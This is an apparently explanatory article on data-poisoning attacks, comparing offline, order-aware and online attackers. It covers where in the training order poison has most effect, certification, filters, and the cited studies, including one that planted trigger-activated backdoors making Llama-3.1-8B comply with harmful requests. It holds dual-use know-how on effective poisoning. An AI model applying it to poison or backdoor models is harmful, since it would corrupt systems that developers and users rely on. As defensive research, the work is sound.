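# Data poisoning when the attacker can and cannot see the training order

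## What a poisoning attacker knows, and when it must act

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker plants or alters some of the training examples but does not touch the finished model. Standard learning procedures then "inadvertently optimize an adversarial objective", as the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts it. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) lists untargeted attacks, which reduce overall accuracy; targeted attacks, which force a chosen output on a few selected inputs; and backdoors, which make the model misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase in the prompt.

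Any analysis has to limit the attacker, since someone who can rewrite the whole dataset can teach the model anything. This limit is called the poisoning budget. Sosnin and colleagues use two versions. In one, the attacker may alter up to *n* examples, each by a bounded amount. In the other, it may replace up to *n* examples with almost anything. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the budget as a fixed probability ε that the learner receives a poisoned example at each training step. The attacker then can't choose which steps to poison, as it sometimes can when the budget is a number of examples.

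### How training uses its data

Large models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative of it. The learner starts from some initial parameters θ and makes a long series of small corrections. For each one it takes a batch, a small group of examples, works out how the error on that batch changes as the parameters change (the gradient), and takes a short step in the direction that reduces the error:

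θ(new) = θ(old) − (η / |B|) × [sum over the examples *z* in batch *B* of the gradient of loss(θ(old), *z*)]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and |B| is the number of examples in the batch. Order matters because the learner computes each gradient at its current parameters, so the same example can push the model one way at step 10 and another at step 10,000. Later steps can also undo earlier ones.

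Textbook SGD draws examples at random with replacement. *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions* (2023) points out that in *n* draws from *n* examples, some may come up more than once and others not at all. When *n* is large, more than a third of the examples typically never come up in those draws. Practitioners mostly use what Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, calls Shuffling SGD. They divide training into epochs, and in each epoch the learner goes through the whole dataset exactly once, in an order set by a permutation. Random reshuffling draws a new permutation for every epoch, while single shuffling draws one at the start and reuses it. The incremental gradient method has no randomness and cycles through a fixed order, which could be the order the data came in or one that an adversary chose, according to Mishchenko, Khaled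 and Richtárik (2020) in *Random Reshuffling*.

Reshuffling is the standard choice in deep learning. Liu proved that, for smooth convex problems, reshuffling has a convergence guarantee at least as good as that of drawing with replacement, at any reasonable learning rate and after any number of epochs.

The shuffling recipes differ in how much of the order an attacker can learn by watching. Under any kind of shuffling, someone who knows the dataset and has watched 90% of an epoch knows exactly which examples remain, though not their order. With single shuffling, someone who watches the first epoch also learns the order of all the others, whereas reshuffling draws a new order each epoch. An attacker may not need to watch at all, because software usually generates the permutations from a seed, a starting number for its random-number generator, and someone who has the seed and the code can work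 out the order of every epoch in advance.

### Three kinds of knowledge and a deadline

An attacker may know the rest of the training data, the order in which the learner will use it, and the current state of the model. Real attackers hold these separate pieces of knowledge in odd combinations. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers an attacker who can publish on the web like anyone else but knows none of the three, not even which pages a crawler will collect. Most proofs assume the other extreme. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) assumes the attacker knows the architecture, initial parameters, data and training settings, because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

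The attacker also has a deadline, after which it can no longer change a given example. Combining knowledge and deadline gives three types of attacker.

- An *offline* attacker (also called static) fixes all its poisoned data before training starts and does not know the order. It may have read the entire dataset or none of it.
- An *order-aware* attacker also commits before training starts, but it knows the whole sequence, order included. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied this attacker, and later authors call it clairvoyant.
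- An *online* attacker (also called dynamic or adaptive) works while training runs. In the version of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, it sees the current model and everything that has arrived so far, and it can alter the example now arriving. It cannot go back, and it knows neither the coming examples nor the distribution that produces them.

An attacker who knows the training order, the initial parameters and the algorithm can run the training on its own machine and compute every intermediate model beforehand. It would therefore learn nothing from seeing the current model during training, as an online attacker can. This is why Sosnin and colleagues can treat their all-knowing attacker as covering adversaries who adapt during training.

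An online attacker cannot always choose when to insert poison. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compare an attacker who knows the whole stream and can insert poison at any position with one who knows only the past and can insert it only at positions fixed in advance. The second attacker can adapt what it inserts but not when it inserts it. The attacker in Bose and colleagues' work cannot choose the timing either, because the poisoned steps are selected at random.

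### Why the three do not form a ladder

The order-aware attacker is at least as strong as an offline attacker with the same data and budget, because it can always ignore the order and do what the offline attacker would have done. The online attacker has no fixed place in a ranking by strength.

Suppose that an attacker can corrupt only one example, and that one example in the dataset matters far more than the rest, perhaps because it is the only one of a rare category. An offline attacker who has read the dataset can simply corrupt that example. An online attacker who can't see future examples must decide, as each one arrives, whether to corrupt it or wait for a better one. This is the secretary problem. If the attacker can only rank each example against those it has already seen, the best possible rule selects the top example about 37% of the time in a long stream. *Online Adversarial Attacks*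 (2021) connects a generalisation of this problem to an attacker who must pick *k* items from a stream of *n*. The paper's attacks target the inputs of a trained model rather than its training data, but the attacker faces the same choice between acting now and waiting.

So reading the dataset can beat watching the run. With a learner that forgets, it goes the other way.

### A learner that forgets

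Take a learner that estimates an average from a stream of numbers by the rule

*w*′ = 0.9*w* + 0.1*z*

where *w* is the current estimate and *z* the number that has just arrived. This is SGD with batches of one, a learning rate of 0.1 and the squared error ½(*w* − *z*)² as its loss: the gradient is *w* − *z*, and *w* − 0.1(*w* − *z*) gives the rule above. Bose and colleagues use the same rule, with a general learning rate and optional noise, as their own first test case.

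Suppose the run lasts 100 steps and starts at *w* = 0, and every clean number is 0. The attacker controls ten of the hundred points and sets each to 1, the largest value the learner accepts. The final estimate then equals the poisoned points' share of the total weight.

A point that arrives at step *t* enters with weight 0.1, and each of the remaining 100 − *t* steps multiplies that weight by 0.9, so its final weight is 0.1 × 0.9^(100 − *t*). These final weights add up to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, for the last ten positions and 0.005% for the first ten. All hundred add up to almost exactly 1, so a point in a random position has a weight of 1% on average, and ten random points have a combined weight of 10% on average, the same as in a plain mean. The combined weight of the ten points varies between shuffles, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

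The offline attacker therefore gets 10% on average, however carefully it has studied the data. The order-aware attacker corrupts the ten examples due last and gets 65%. The online attacker also gets 65%, without knowing the future data, by waiting until step 91. It does need to know the stopping time, however. If it had guessed that the run would end at step 60 and used its budget on steps 51 to 60, it would have finished with just under 1%. Bose and colleagues use a different budget, in which every step has a 10% chance of being poisoned. The attacker then cannot wait, and even one that sees everything averages 10% in this example.

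More of this carries over to real models than one might expect, but the formula has to allow for a step size that changes over time. If *w*′ = (1 − α)*w* + α*z* with a different α at each step, the final weight of point *i* is α(*i*) multiplied by (1 − α(*j*)) for every later step *j*. *Power Lines* (2025) applies this formula to language models trained with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, with α equal to the learning rate times the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters). It builds on *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024), which showed that the parameters of such a model are a moving average of its past updates. *Straight to Zero* (2025) stresses that how much any one update counts at the end depends on the entire schedule of learning rates.

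How much an attacker gains from knowing the order depends on the schedule for α. If α = 1/*t* at step *t*, all hundred points end up with a weight of exactly 1/100, so the rule gives the plain mean and knowing the order gives no advantage. If α instead falls in a straight line from 0.1 at the first step to 0.001 at the last, roughly as learning rates fall in many training runs, the last ten positions carry only about 5% of the weight, less than ten random positions would carry on average. The best ten are steps 65 to 74, with about 19%, so an attacker who knows the order can still nearly double its influence. An attacker who has only heard that late data count most, and so poisons the last ten positions, would do worse than by choosing positions at random.

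Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment on a real model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. They placed the poisoned examples at the beginning of the run, at the end, or throughout. At a constant learning rate, the effect of poison at the beginning mostly faded, while poison at the end worked well given 100 or more poisoned examples. When the learning rate fell linearly, poison at the end was ineffective, which they attributed to the tiny steps at that stage. So far, these results match what the moving average would predict.

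The toy example is a reasonable guide to how a model forgets during training, but not to how easily it learns. It would not have predicted that spread-out poison did best overall, including at a constant rate. It also doesn't explain why 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor when they came before the clean data in fine-tuning, but not when they came after it, because a point's weight in a moving average never depends on what came before it. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this path dependence and call for more work on it.

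### Who moves first

A short inequality covers all of these cases. Write *L*(*a*, π) for the harm that results when the attacker makes the corruption *a* (which examples it changes, and into what) and the learner uses the data in order π. Write E for the average over the learner's random choice of order. Then

max over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, π)]  ≤  E[max over *a* of *L*(*a*, π)]  ≤  max over *a* and π of *L*(*a*, π)

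On the left, the attacker picks its corruption and the learner shuffles afterwards. That is the offline attacker at its best, with full knowledge of the dataset. In the middle the learner shuffles first, and the attacker picks the best corruption for the order it sees: the order-aware attacker. On the right the attacker picks the order as well. (A learner with the worst possible luck in its shuffle would suffer the same harm.)

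The proof has two steps. First, for any order, a fixed corruption does no more harm than the most harmful corruption for that order, and averaging over orders preserves this inequality. Second, an average never exceeds the maximum.

In the example the three values are 10%, 65% and 65%. The order-aware attacker gains nothing more by setting the order, because it can already corrupt whichever examples come last. If the attacker is instead a contributor who supplied ten particular examples and can decide only what they contain, knowing the order doesn't help it push the estimate up, since it would set all ten to 1 anyway. The values then become 10%, 10% and 65%, and the extra danger comes entirely from someone tampering with the shuffle. How much the order helps an attacker therefore depends on what the attacker can choose.

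An online attacker with the same budget and the same knowledge of the dataset achieves a value between those of the offline and order-aware attackers. It does at least as well as the offline attacker because it can carry out the offline plan and ignore everything it sees. It does no better than the order-aware attacker because, for any given order, the order-aware attacker could have chosen the same actions in advance. This reasoning is standard in the theory of sequential decisions. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses planners who can "see the future" to bound what ordinary planners can achieve, and notes that such bounds can be quite loose.

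The online attacker must know the dataset as well as the offline attacker does, or it can fall below the offline value, as it does with the single rare example. If the learner makes other random choices during training, such as adding noise, π must include those too. Otherwise the online attacker sees noise that the attacker who is supposed to know everything does not, and the upper bound fails.

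A guarantee against the order-aware attacker also holds against the online and offline attackers, but one proved only against the offline attacker may not hold against the other two.

### Two kinds of certificate, and two kinds of probability

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can change a prediction, or raise the loss, beyond a stated bound.

A deterministic certificate holds with certainty for every permitted attack, whatever the attacker knows and whenever it acts. In the example, one can certify that ten corrupted values between 0 and 1 never move the final estimate by more than about 0.65. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) traces the existing deterministic certificates mainly to methods that split the data among many models and combine their outputs. It also mentions differential privacy (training that limits how much any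 one example can influence the model) as a source of statistical guarantees.

A deterministic certificate may still cover only one training order. The certificate of Sosnin and colleagues applies to one seed, which fixes the initial parameters and the order, and it assumes that each poisoned example takes the exact place of the example it replaced. Their attacker knows that order. In the notation above, they bound the maximum over *a* of *L*(*a*, π) for a single π. Anyone who reshuffles the data and trains again needs a new certificate.

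A probabilistic certificate holds with a stated probability, and here the literature uses one word for two things.

The probability in a certificate may be over the randomness in training. Ten examples chosen without knowledge of the order carry 10% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of about six points. A one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only this mean and standard deviation, implies that they carry more than 30% in at most 9% of shuffles. So an offline attacker moves the estimate by more than 0.3 with a probability of at most 9%. This certificate is far tighter than the deterministic one, but it does not hold against the order-aware attacker, which moves the estimate by 0.65 in every shuffle. It relies on hidden randomness, meaning random choices by the learner that the attacker cannot see when it commits.

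The probability may instead concern the defender's own calculation. Suppose the defender doesn't have Chebyshev's inequality. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten points among a hundred, too many to check, so the defender simulates 10,000 random shuffles and counts how often the poison carries more than 30%. By a standard bound, the chance that the simulated frequency understates the true one by more than two percentage points is below 0.04%. This figure describes statistical confidence in the estimate, and the defender can make it as small as it likes by simulating more shuffles. Reducing how often a shuffle actually favours the attacker requires a different way of training.

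Many certificates involve the second kind of probability because they come from sampling. The best-known family is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to a model's inputs. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses it as the main example of probabilistic certification. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) states one of its guarantees "with probability 1 − δ" over the random draws of the certification procedure. Some certificates involve both kinds. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticizes practical guarantees of this sort for becoming the probability of a probability. Such a guarantee has one parameter for the error rate the user will tolerate and another for the chance that the true rate is higher.

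The 9% figure no longer holds if the attacker learns the shuffle before committing to its poison. The 0.04% figure remains valid, provided the defender draws fresh simulated shuffles that the attacker can neither predict nor influence. However, it describes random shuffles, so it no longer applies to an attacker who knows the actual training order in advance.

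## Attackers who know the whole training order in advance

Wang and Chaudhuri began the systematic study of order-aware attackers in 2018, and they chose about the simplest learner for which order matters. It is a linear classifier that sorts examples into two classes and learns by online gradient descent, which is SGD with batches of one and a single pass through the data. At step *t* the learner receives features *x*(*t*) and a label *y*(*t*), either +1 or −1, and updates its weights:

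*w*(*t*+1) = *w*(*t*) − η(*t*) × [gradient of loss(*w*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *y*(*t*)) + λ*w*(*t*)]

The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−*y* *w*·*x*)), and the λ term comes from a penalty that keeps the weights small. The attacker knows the ordered stream, the algorithm, its settings and any defence, and may rewrite up to *K* of the *T* examples. The learner clips every feature to the range from −1 to 1, so the attacker cannot succeed with a single example that has huge feature values.

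### The optimisation problem and its gradient

Let *F*(*w*) be the harm done by a classifier with weights *w*. The attacker can change the clean stream in at most *K* positions and looks for the stream that maximises *F*(*w*(*T*)), where *w*(*T*) is the final weights the update rule produces from that stream. If people use the classifier while it is still learning, as with a tool that predicts stock prices, the attacker instead maximises the sum of *F*(*w*(*t*)) over all steps.

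Earlier attacks on offline learners used an optimality condition to calculate how changing a training point would move the learned weights. When a learner has fully minimised a convex loss, the gradient summed over the dataset is zero. This condition (one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) still holds after the attacker slightly changes a training point and the learner retrains, so differentiating it gives the movement of the minimum without tracing the learner's path to it. Online gradient descent satisfies no such condition, because it stops when the data run out, whether or not the weights have reached a minimum.

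Wang and Chaudhuri go back through the run with the chain rule instead. The example at position *t* affects *w*(*t*+1), which affects *w*(*t*+2), and so on to the end:

∂*F*/∂*x*(*t*) = ∂*F*/∂*w*(*T*) × ∂*w*(*T*)/∂*w*(*T*−1) × … × ∂*w*(*t*+2)/∂*w*(*t*+1) × ∂*w*(*t*+1)/∂*x*(*t*)

For logistic regression, each factor in the middle is the matrix

∂*w*(*s*+1)/∂*w*(*s*) = (1 − λη(*s*)) *I* − η(*s*) *p*(*s*)(1 − *p*(*s*)) *x*(*s*)*x*(*s*)ᵀ

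where *I* is the identity matrix and *p*(*s*) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. (Their appendix has 2λ in place of λ, which would fit a penalty twice as large as the one they state.) These matrices do the job that the repeated factor of 0.9 did in the moving average. An early example passes through many of them and a late one through few, so two identical examples at different positions have different gradients. Neighbouring positions share most of their factors, so the attacker can work backwards from the end and get all *T* gradients in time proportional to *T* times the square of the number of features.

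Two changes make the problem suitable for gradient ascent. The error rate is a count of mistakes and has no useful gradient, so the attacker instead uses the logistic loss on its own validation set. Maximising that loss directly tends to get stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label. Wang and Chaudhuri avoid this by flipping all the validation labels and steering the learner towards fitting the flipped set.

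### Choosing the positions

The gradient shows how to change a given example, but the attacker must also choose which examples to change. There are about 10^55 ways to choose 40 positions out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri try three shortcuts.

The Incremental attack is greedy. It computes the gradient for every position, takes a small step on the example with the largest gradient, and repeats until it has altered *K* different examples or stops improving. It is slow and can get stuck in a local optimum. The Interval attack alters *K* consecutive examples. It slides a window along the stream, optimises the examples inside it at each position, and keeps the best window.

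The Teach-and-Reinforce attack suits an attacker who wants to cause harm throughout the run. It uses a fraction α of the budget on the first examples, to teach the learner a bad classifier, and spaces the rest evenly through the stream so that clean data don't correct it. Wang and Chaudhuri tried α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept the best.

### What the attacks achieved

The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets: a synthetic mixture of two-dimensional Gaussians, handwritten digits (1 against 7), pictures of clothing (sandals against boots) and spam emails. The learner started from a classifier already trained on separate clean data, and it scored above 90% on test data whenever the stream was clean. For comparison, one order-blind attacker generated poison with an older method designed for offline learners and put it in random positions. Another flipped labels at the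 start, at the end or at random, and Wang and Chaudhuri reported the best result of the three.

They plotted the accuracy losses, averaged over eight runs, and stated their conclusions qualitatively in the text. The best order-aware attack beat both baselines. The gradient-based attacks were highly effective on every dataset except the synthetic one. Incremental and Interval did best when only the final classifier counted, and Teach-and-Reinforce did best when harm added up over the run.

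This comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the order, because the order-blind attacker also built its poison for a different kind of learner. A fairer comparison would use an order-blind attacker that knows the victim runs online gradient descent and optimises its poison's average effect across shuffles. This attacker corresponds to the left-hand side of the inequality in the previous section.

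The positions that the Incremental and Interval attacks chose are more informative:

| Learning rate | Only the final classifier counts | Harm adds up over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay, proportional to 1/√*t* | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay, proportional to 1/*t* | Start | Start |

The spread-out choices came from the Incremental attack on the two image datasets. Teach-and-Reinforce also favoured the start under fast decay, where it most often used α = 0.75, the largest value available.

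### Why fast decay was the most vulnerable

All three attacks did more damage under fast decay than under the other schedules. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that the steps shrink so quickly that a few initial examples largely determine the classifier.

A rough calculation supports them. It replaces each matrix in the chain with the number 1 − η(*s*)(λ + *h*), where *h* measures how strongly a typical example pulls the model back after a disturbance. The influence of position *t* is then η(*t*) multiplied by these numbers for all later steps. Wang and Chaudhuri set λ to 0.4 and, on every dataset except the spam one, used learning rates of 0.25/*t* (fast), 0.1/√*t* (slow) and 0.005 (constant). With *h* set to 1 for illustration, the first 40 positions carry 39% of the total influence of the stream under fast decay. Under each of the other two schedules, the last 40 carry the largest share,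 about 25%.

The conclusion about positions does not depend much on *h*. For any value between about 0.4 and 3.6, the first position outweighs the last under fast decay and the last outweighs the first under slow decay, as in the experiments. At *h* = 3.6, fast decay gives every position the same influence, just as α = 1/*t* did for the moving average. A rate that falls as 1/*t* is therefore dangerous only if it starts too low, because the steps on later examples are then too small to correct the effect of the early ones.

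As a remedy, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the weights over the second half of the run, so that no classifier depends heavily on a few points. They left open how vulnerable averaging is to attack, and no later work seems to have tested it against these attacks. In the rough calculation with *h* = 1, averaging would cut the share of the 40 best-placed positions from about 25% to under 20% for the constant and slowly decaying rates. For fast decay, where the share is already highest, averaging would raise it from 39% to about 44%, because the average brings back earlier classifiers, in which the first examples had faded less.

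### Evidence from neural networks

These were small linear models, and Wang and Chaudhuri named neural networks as the next step. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute the chain-rule gradient exactly for neural networks with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. The main obstacle was memory, because the backward pass needs every intermediate state of the model. Their method stores a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training, which works only if the data order and all other randomness are fixed.

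They then used this gradient for an attack that does not depend on any one order. In each round, they reshuffled the training set, trained a new image classifier from scratch, and adjusted the poison. With 1,000 of 40,000 images poisoned, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The poison also worked against a more conventional training procedure, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. An attacker who cannot see the order but has a good optimiser can therefore do far more damage than the 2018 baseline suggested, and some of the advantage Wang and Chaudhuri measured probably came from better optimisation.

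Position also matters in language models, but less simply than in the linear case. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used the same product of matrices to estimate the effect of removing an example from the one step at which a model used it. In a 410-million-parameter language model, influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. The analysis also shows that an early example loses influence when similar examples follow it. By that logic, early poison should last longest if it concerns something the clean data never mention, such as a rare trigger phrase. In a direct check reported in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), removing examples during a short window changed the loss most when the window matched the stage at which their estimated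 influence peaked.

Souly and colleagues poisoned a language model at different points in its pretraining and found that the timing hardly affected how many poisoned batches they needed to plant a backdoor. They took checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through its 143,000 training batches, and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. Four batches were enough in every case. With the original learning rates, the number was roughly the same, but the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly. The learning rate mattered more in their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, where cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

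An attacker who knows the order can also use earlier steps to make a later one more damaging. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that reacts to the model as it trains and also knows in advance which batch will come last. The attacker used the steps before that batch to make the model fragile to it while keeping accuracy nearly normal. When the attacker could make only limited changes to images, poisoning the final batch alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.4% to 80.5%. With the earlier preparation, the final batch lowered it from 81.3% to 69.4%. The largest drop, from 82% to 28% in one step, came from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker tampers with the updates that participants send in as well as the data.

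### Filters against an order-aware attacker

In 2019 Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri turned to learners that discard suspicious examples. The 2018 and 2019 papers both use "semi-online" for an attacker who knows the whole stream and cares about the final classifier, but they use "fully-online" differently. In the 2018 paper, a fully-online attacker also knows the whole stream but cares about the harm summed over the run. In the 2019 paper, the term means the weaker attacker from the previous section, who sees only the past and inserts examples at preset positions. The results on filters start with the semi-online attacker.

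The attacker may insert up to *K* new examples anywhere, and it wants to bring a logistic classifier within ε of a target θ\* it chooses. Because the learning rate is constant, the attacker puts its examples at the end.

Suppose first that the filter accepts any example whose feature vector has length at most *R*. The attacker looks at the current weights θ and submits an example with label +1 whose features point from θ towards θ\*. With the logistic loss, this example moves the weights in the direction of its features, which is straight towards the target. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that each insertion removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If each insertion removed a tenth of the distance, 44 would take the model from a distance of 1 to 0.01, and 88 to 0.0001. The length of the clean stream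 affects this number only through the weights the model has after training on it. A smaller *R* slows the attack, roughly in proportion when *R* is small, but also makes the filter reject clean data.

Other filters can hinder this attack. As the model nears the target, the poisoned vectors get shorter, so the attack works only if the filter accepts very short vectors in the right direction. Features *x* with label −1 move the model exactly as −*x* with label +1 would. We can therefore flip the signs of the features and label in every negative example, and treat each example the filter permits as a vector along which the learner may move the model.

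If the permitted arrows include all short ones pointing towards the target, the attack succeeds as quickly as before. If they all lie in a convex region that contains no arrow in the target's direction, no attack can reach the target, however many examples it uses. This is because the total movement is a sum of positive multiples of permitted arrows, which always lies in the cone that the region spans. The proof doesn't use the training order, so it holds however much the attacker knows about that order.

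Some filters allow examples that push the model in the right direction, but only if their feature values are large. This can slow the attack or make it impossible. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri give an example with a single weight, which the attacker wants to raise from 0.5 to 1 at a learning rate of 1. One example with a feature value of about 1.63 is enough. If the filter allows only the value 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it allows only 20, at least 551, because the model already classifies such extreme examples with confidence, so each one barely changes the weight. If the filter allows only 2.5, the first example raises the weight to 1.058, and the attacker cannot bring it back down to 1.

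They apply this reasoning to two filters that learn from data. The centroid filter rejects an example that lies too far from the average of its class. The Slab filter, from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages. Both are easy to beat if the threshold is so loose that they accept examples at the origin. With a tight threshold, every permitted example can push the model only one way along a certain direction, so the attacker can't reach a target that lies the other way. The class averages must come from clean data that the attacker can't change, since otherwise the attacker could move the filter.

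The theorem rules out only one particular target, θ\*, so an attacker might still be able to reach another harmful classifier. In the experiments, which used data on breast cancer, film reviews, digits and clothing, the target was the exact reverse of the clean classifier. The Slab filter made that target unreachable even at thresholds that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples, and test error stayed low at those thresholds. The length filter never gave such protection. An attack designed for offline learners did poorly, even though the experimenters placed its poison at the end and gave it the best of about a hundred orderings.

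### What changes when the attacker loses its foresight

The attacker who knows only the past also has a harder goal, because it must cause errors on clean examples throughout the run. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri use two constructed cases to show that its success depends on how fast the learner picks up the task. In both cases, the learner uses the length filter, and there is one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

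In the easy task, each input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Any clean example teaches the whole rule and quickly repairs the damage, so the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples, or about one for each poisoned example. In the hard task, there are 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them, while a poisoned example can push 1,000 weights slightly the wrong way at once. With a probability above 99%, the attacker causes errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. It does this by inserting one poisoned example after every ten clean ones, using only the current weights and no knowledge of which examples come next.

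Experiments in which poison made up 10% of the stream, at random preset positions, followed the same pattern. Errors were lowest on the breast cancer data, which have nine features, and highest on the film reviews, where under weak filters the attacker caused more errors than the number of examples it inserted. Slab was again the best filter. Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the examples mostly worked best, because stricter ones removed so much clean data that learning slowed.

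## Attackers who see the data only as it arrives

An attacker that alters data on its way to the learner must settle each example before it sees the next. Each alteration also changes the model, and so changes what later alterations can achieve. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choices in which each choice affects the situation that follows. It has four parts:

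- The *state* is the learner's current model θ together with the data point *z* that has just arrived.
- The *action* is the altered point *a* that the attacker hands to the learner in place of *z*.
- In the *transition*, the learner updates θ using *a*, and the environment draws the next point at random from a fixed distribution *P*.
- The *cost* is the size of the change from *z* to *a*, plus λ times the distance of the model from the attacker's goal. A large λ describes an attacker who will make big changes to get its way.

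The attacker minimises the expected sum of these costs, weighting a cost *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, for some γ just below 1. It may alter every point if it accepts the added cost, so it never has to save a limited budget of changes for later points.

The attacker knows the learner's update rule but not *P*, so it uses the data it has seen so far in place of *P*. At each step it simulates future data by drawing from past data, works out the best series of alterations for that future, and carries out only the first. When the next point arrives, it plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second planner, which used reinforcement learning before the attack to find a general rule for altering points and never revised the rule.

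### What the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution

Suppose that the attacker's estimate of *P* differs from the true *P* by ε, the total absolute difference between the two distributions. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who plans perfectly for the estimate pays at most

γ · Cmax · ε / (1 − γ)²

more, in expectation, than one who plans perfectly for the true *P*. Cmax is the highest cost possible in a single step, with the lowest set at zero, and γ is the discount factor. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a wrong estimate distorts the forecast of all later costs, which can total Cmax/(1 − γ), and because the attacker relies on such a forecast at every step.

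The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, it is 9,900 ε Cmax, but no attacker's total cost can exceed 100 Cmax, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues also bound ε for a stream drawn from a finite dataset. By that formula, an attacker would need to watch about 14 million draws from a dataset of 1,000 distinct points to get ε that low with 95% confidence. The theorem does show that the loss shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* observations. But this loss is measured against someone who knows the distribution, so the comparison with an order-aware attacker has to come from the experiments.

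### Why planning worked and greed did not

In the simplest experiment, the data came from two overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The learner kept two cluster centres, which started at −2 and +2. Each new point moved the nearer centre about 1% of the way towards itself. Clean data would have brought the centres to −1 and +1, but the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. The run lasted 500 steps, with λ = 10.

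| Attacker | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy: minimises the current step's cost | 3372 |
| Replans at each step, looking 100 steps ahead | 1265 |
| Uses a rule learned beforehand | 1267 |
| Knows the whole future sequence | 1256 |

Planning closed more than 99% of the gap between no attack and perfect foresight, and greed about 11%.

The greedy attacker failed because its objective penalises an alteration at once, while the effect on the learner fades slowly. In a rough calculation where each point moves only the nearer centre and each centre gets half the points, a shift in a centre fades by about 0.5% per step on average. With the attacker's discount of 1% per step, the total benefit of the shift is about 67 times its benefit at the first step, but the greedy attacker counts only the first step. It therefore moves each point by only a tenth of the distance its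 centre still has to go, and the right-hand centre settles at about 1.2. An attacker who counts the whole benefit would hold that centre at about 2.7. The planners in the experiment behaved like this second attacker, making large, heavily penalised changes early on to drive the centres quickly towards the targets, then smaller changes to keep them there.

The same pattern held on ten tasks with real data, five in clustering and five in logistic regression, each 300 steps long. The attacker that replanned at every step did as well as one with perfect foresight on all seven tasks where it could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and the rule learned beforehand did better. The greedy attacker did barely better than no attack on all ten tasks. In several of the logistic-regression tasks, Zhang and colleagues saw the planners' cumulative cost rise above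 that of no attack during the first 50 or so steps and then fall much faster. They point out that a planner that looks only one step ahead is the greedy attacker, so one with a short look-ahead falls between the greedy attacker and a planner that looks far ahead.

Foresight added so little because the points came independently from one unchanging distribution and each moved the model only slightly. Here the attacker needs to know what future data will be like on average, which it can learn from past data. Foresight would help more if the distribution changed partway through, or if one rare example affected the model far more than the rest.

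### A threshold in attack strength

Greed can work well if the attacker gives the next step enough weight. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied this in a teacher-student model, a framework that physicists use to analyse learning exactly. A "teacher" function supplies the clean labels, and a "student" of the same form learns from them. The attacker has a target function that it wants the student to learn instead. It changes only the labels, replacing each one with the mixture

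(1 − *a*) × clean label + *a* × target label

The label is clean at *a* = 0 and is exactly what the attacker wants the student to learn at *a* = 1. The attacker's loss at each step is ½*Ca*² plus half the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the target's, with both terms in units of the squared difference between teacher and target. *C* sets how heavily tampering is penalized, and 1/*C* measures the strength of the attack.

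With a linear student and very large batches, if the attacker holds *a* constant, the student eventually learns the mixed labels and ends up a fraction *a* of the way from teacher to target. The attacker's objective at each step is then to minimize ½*Ca*² + ½(1 − *a*)², which is lowest at *a* = 1/(1 + *C*). As the penalty on tampering, *C*, falls, the student's end point moves smoothly towards the target.

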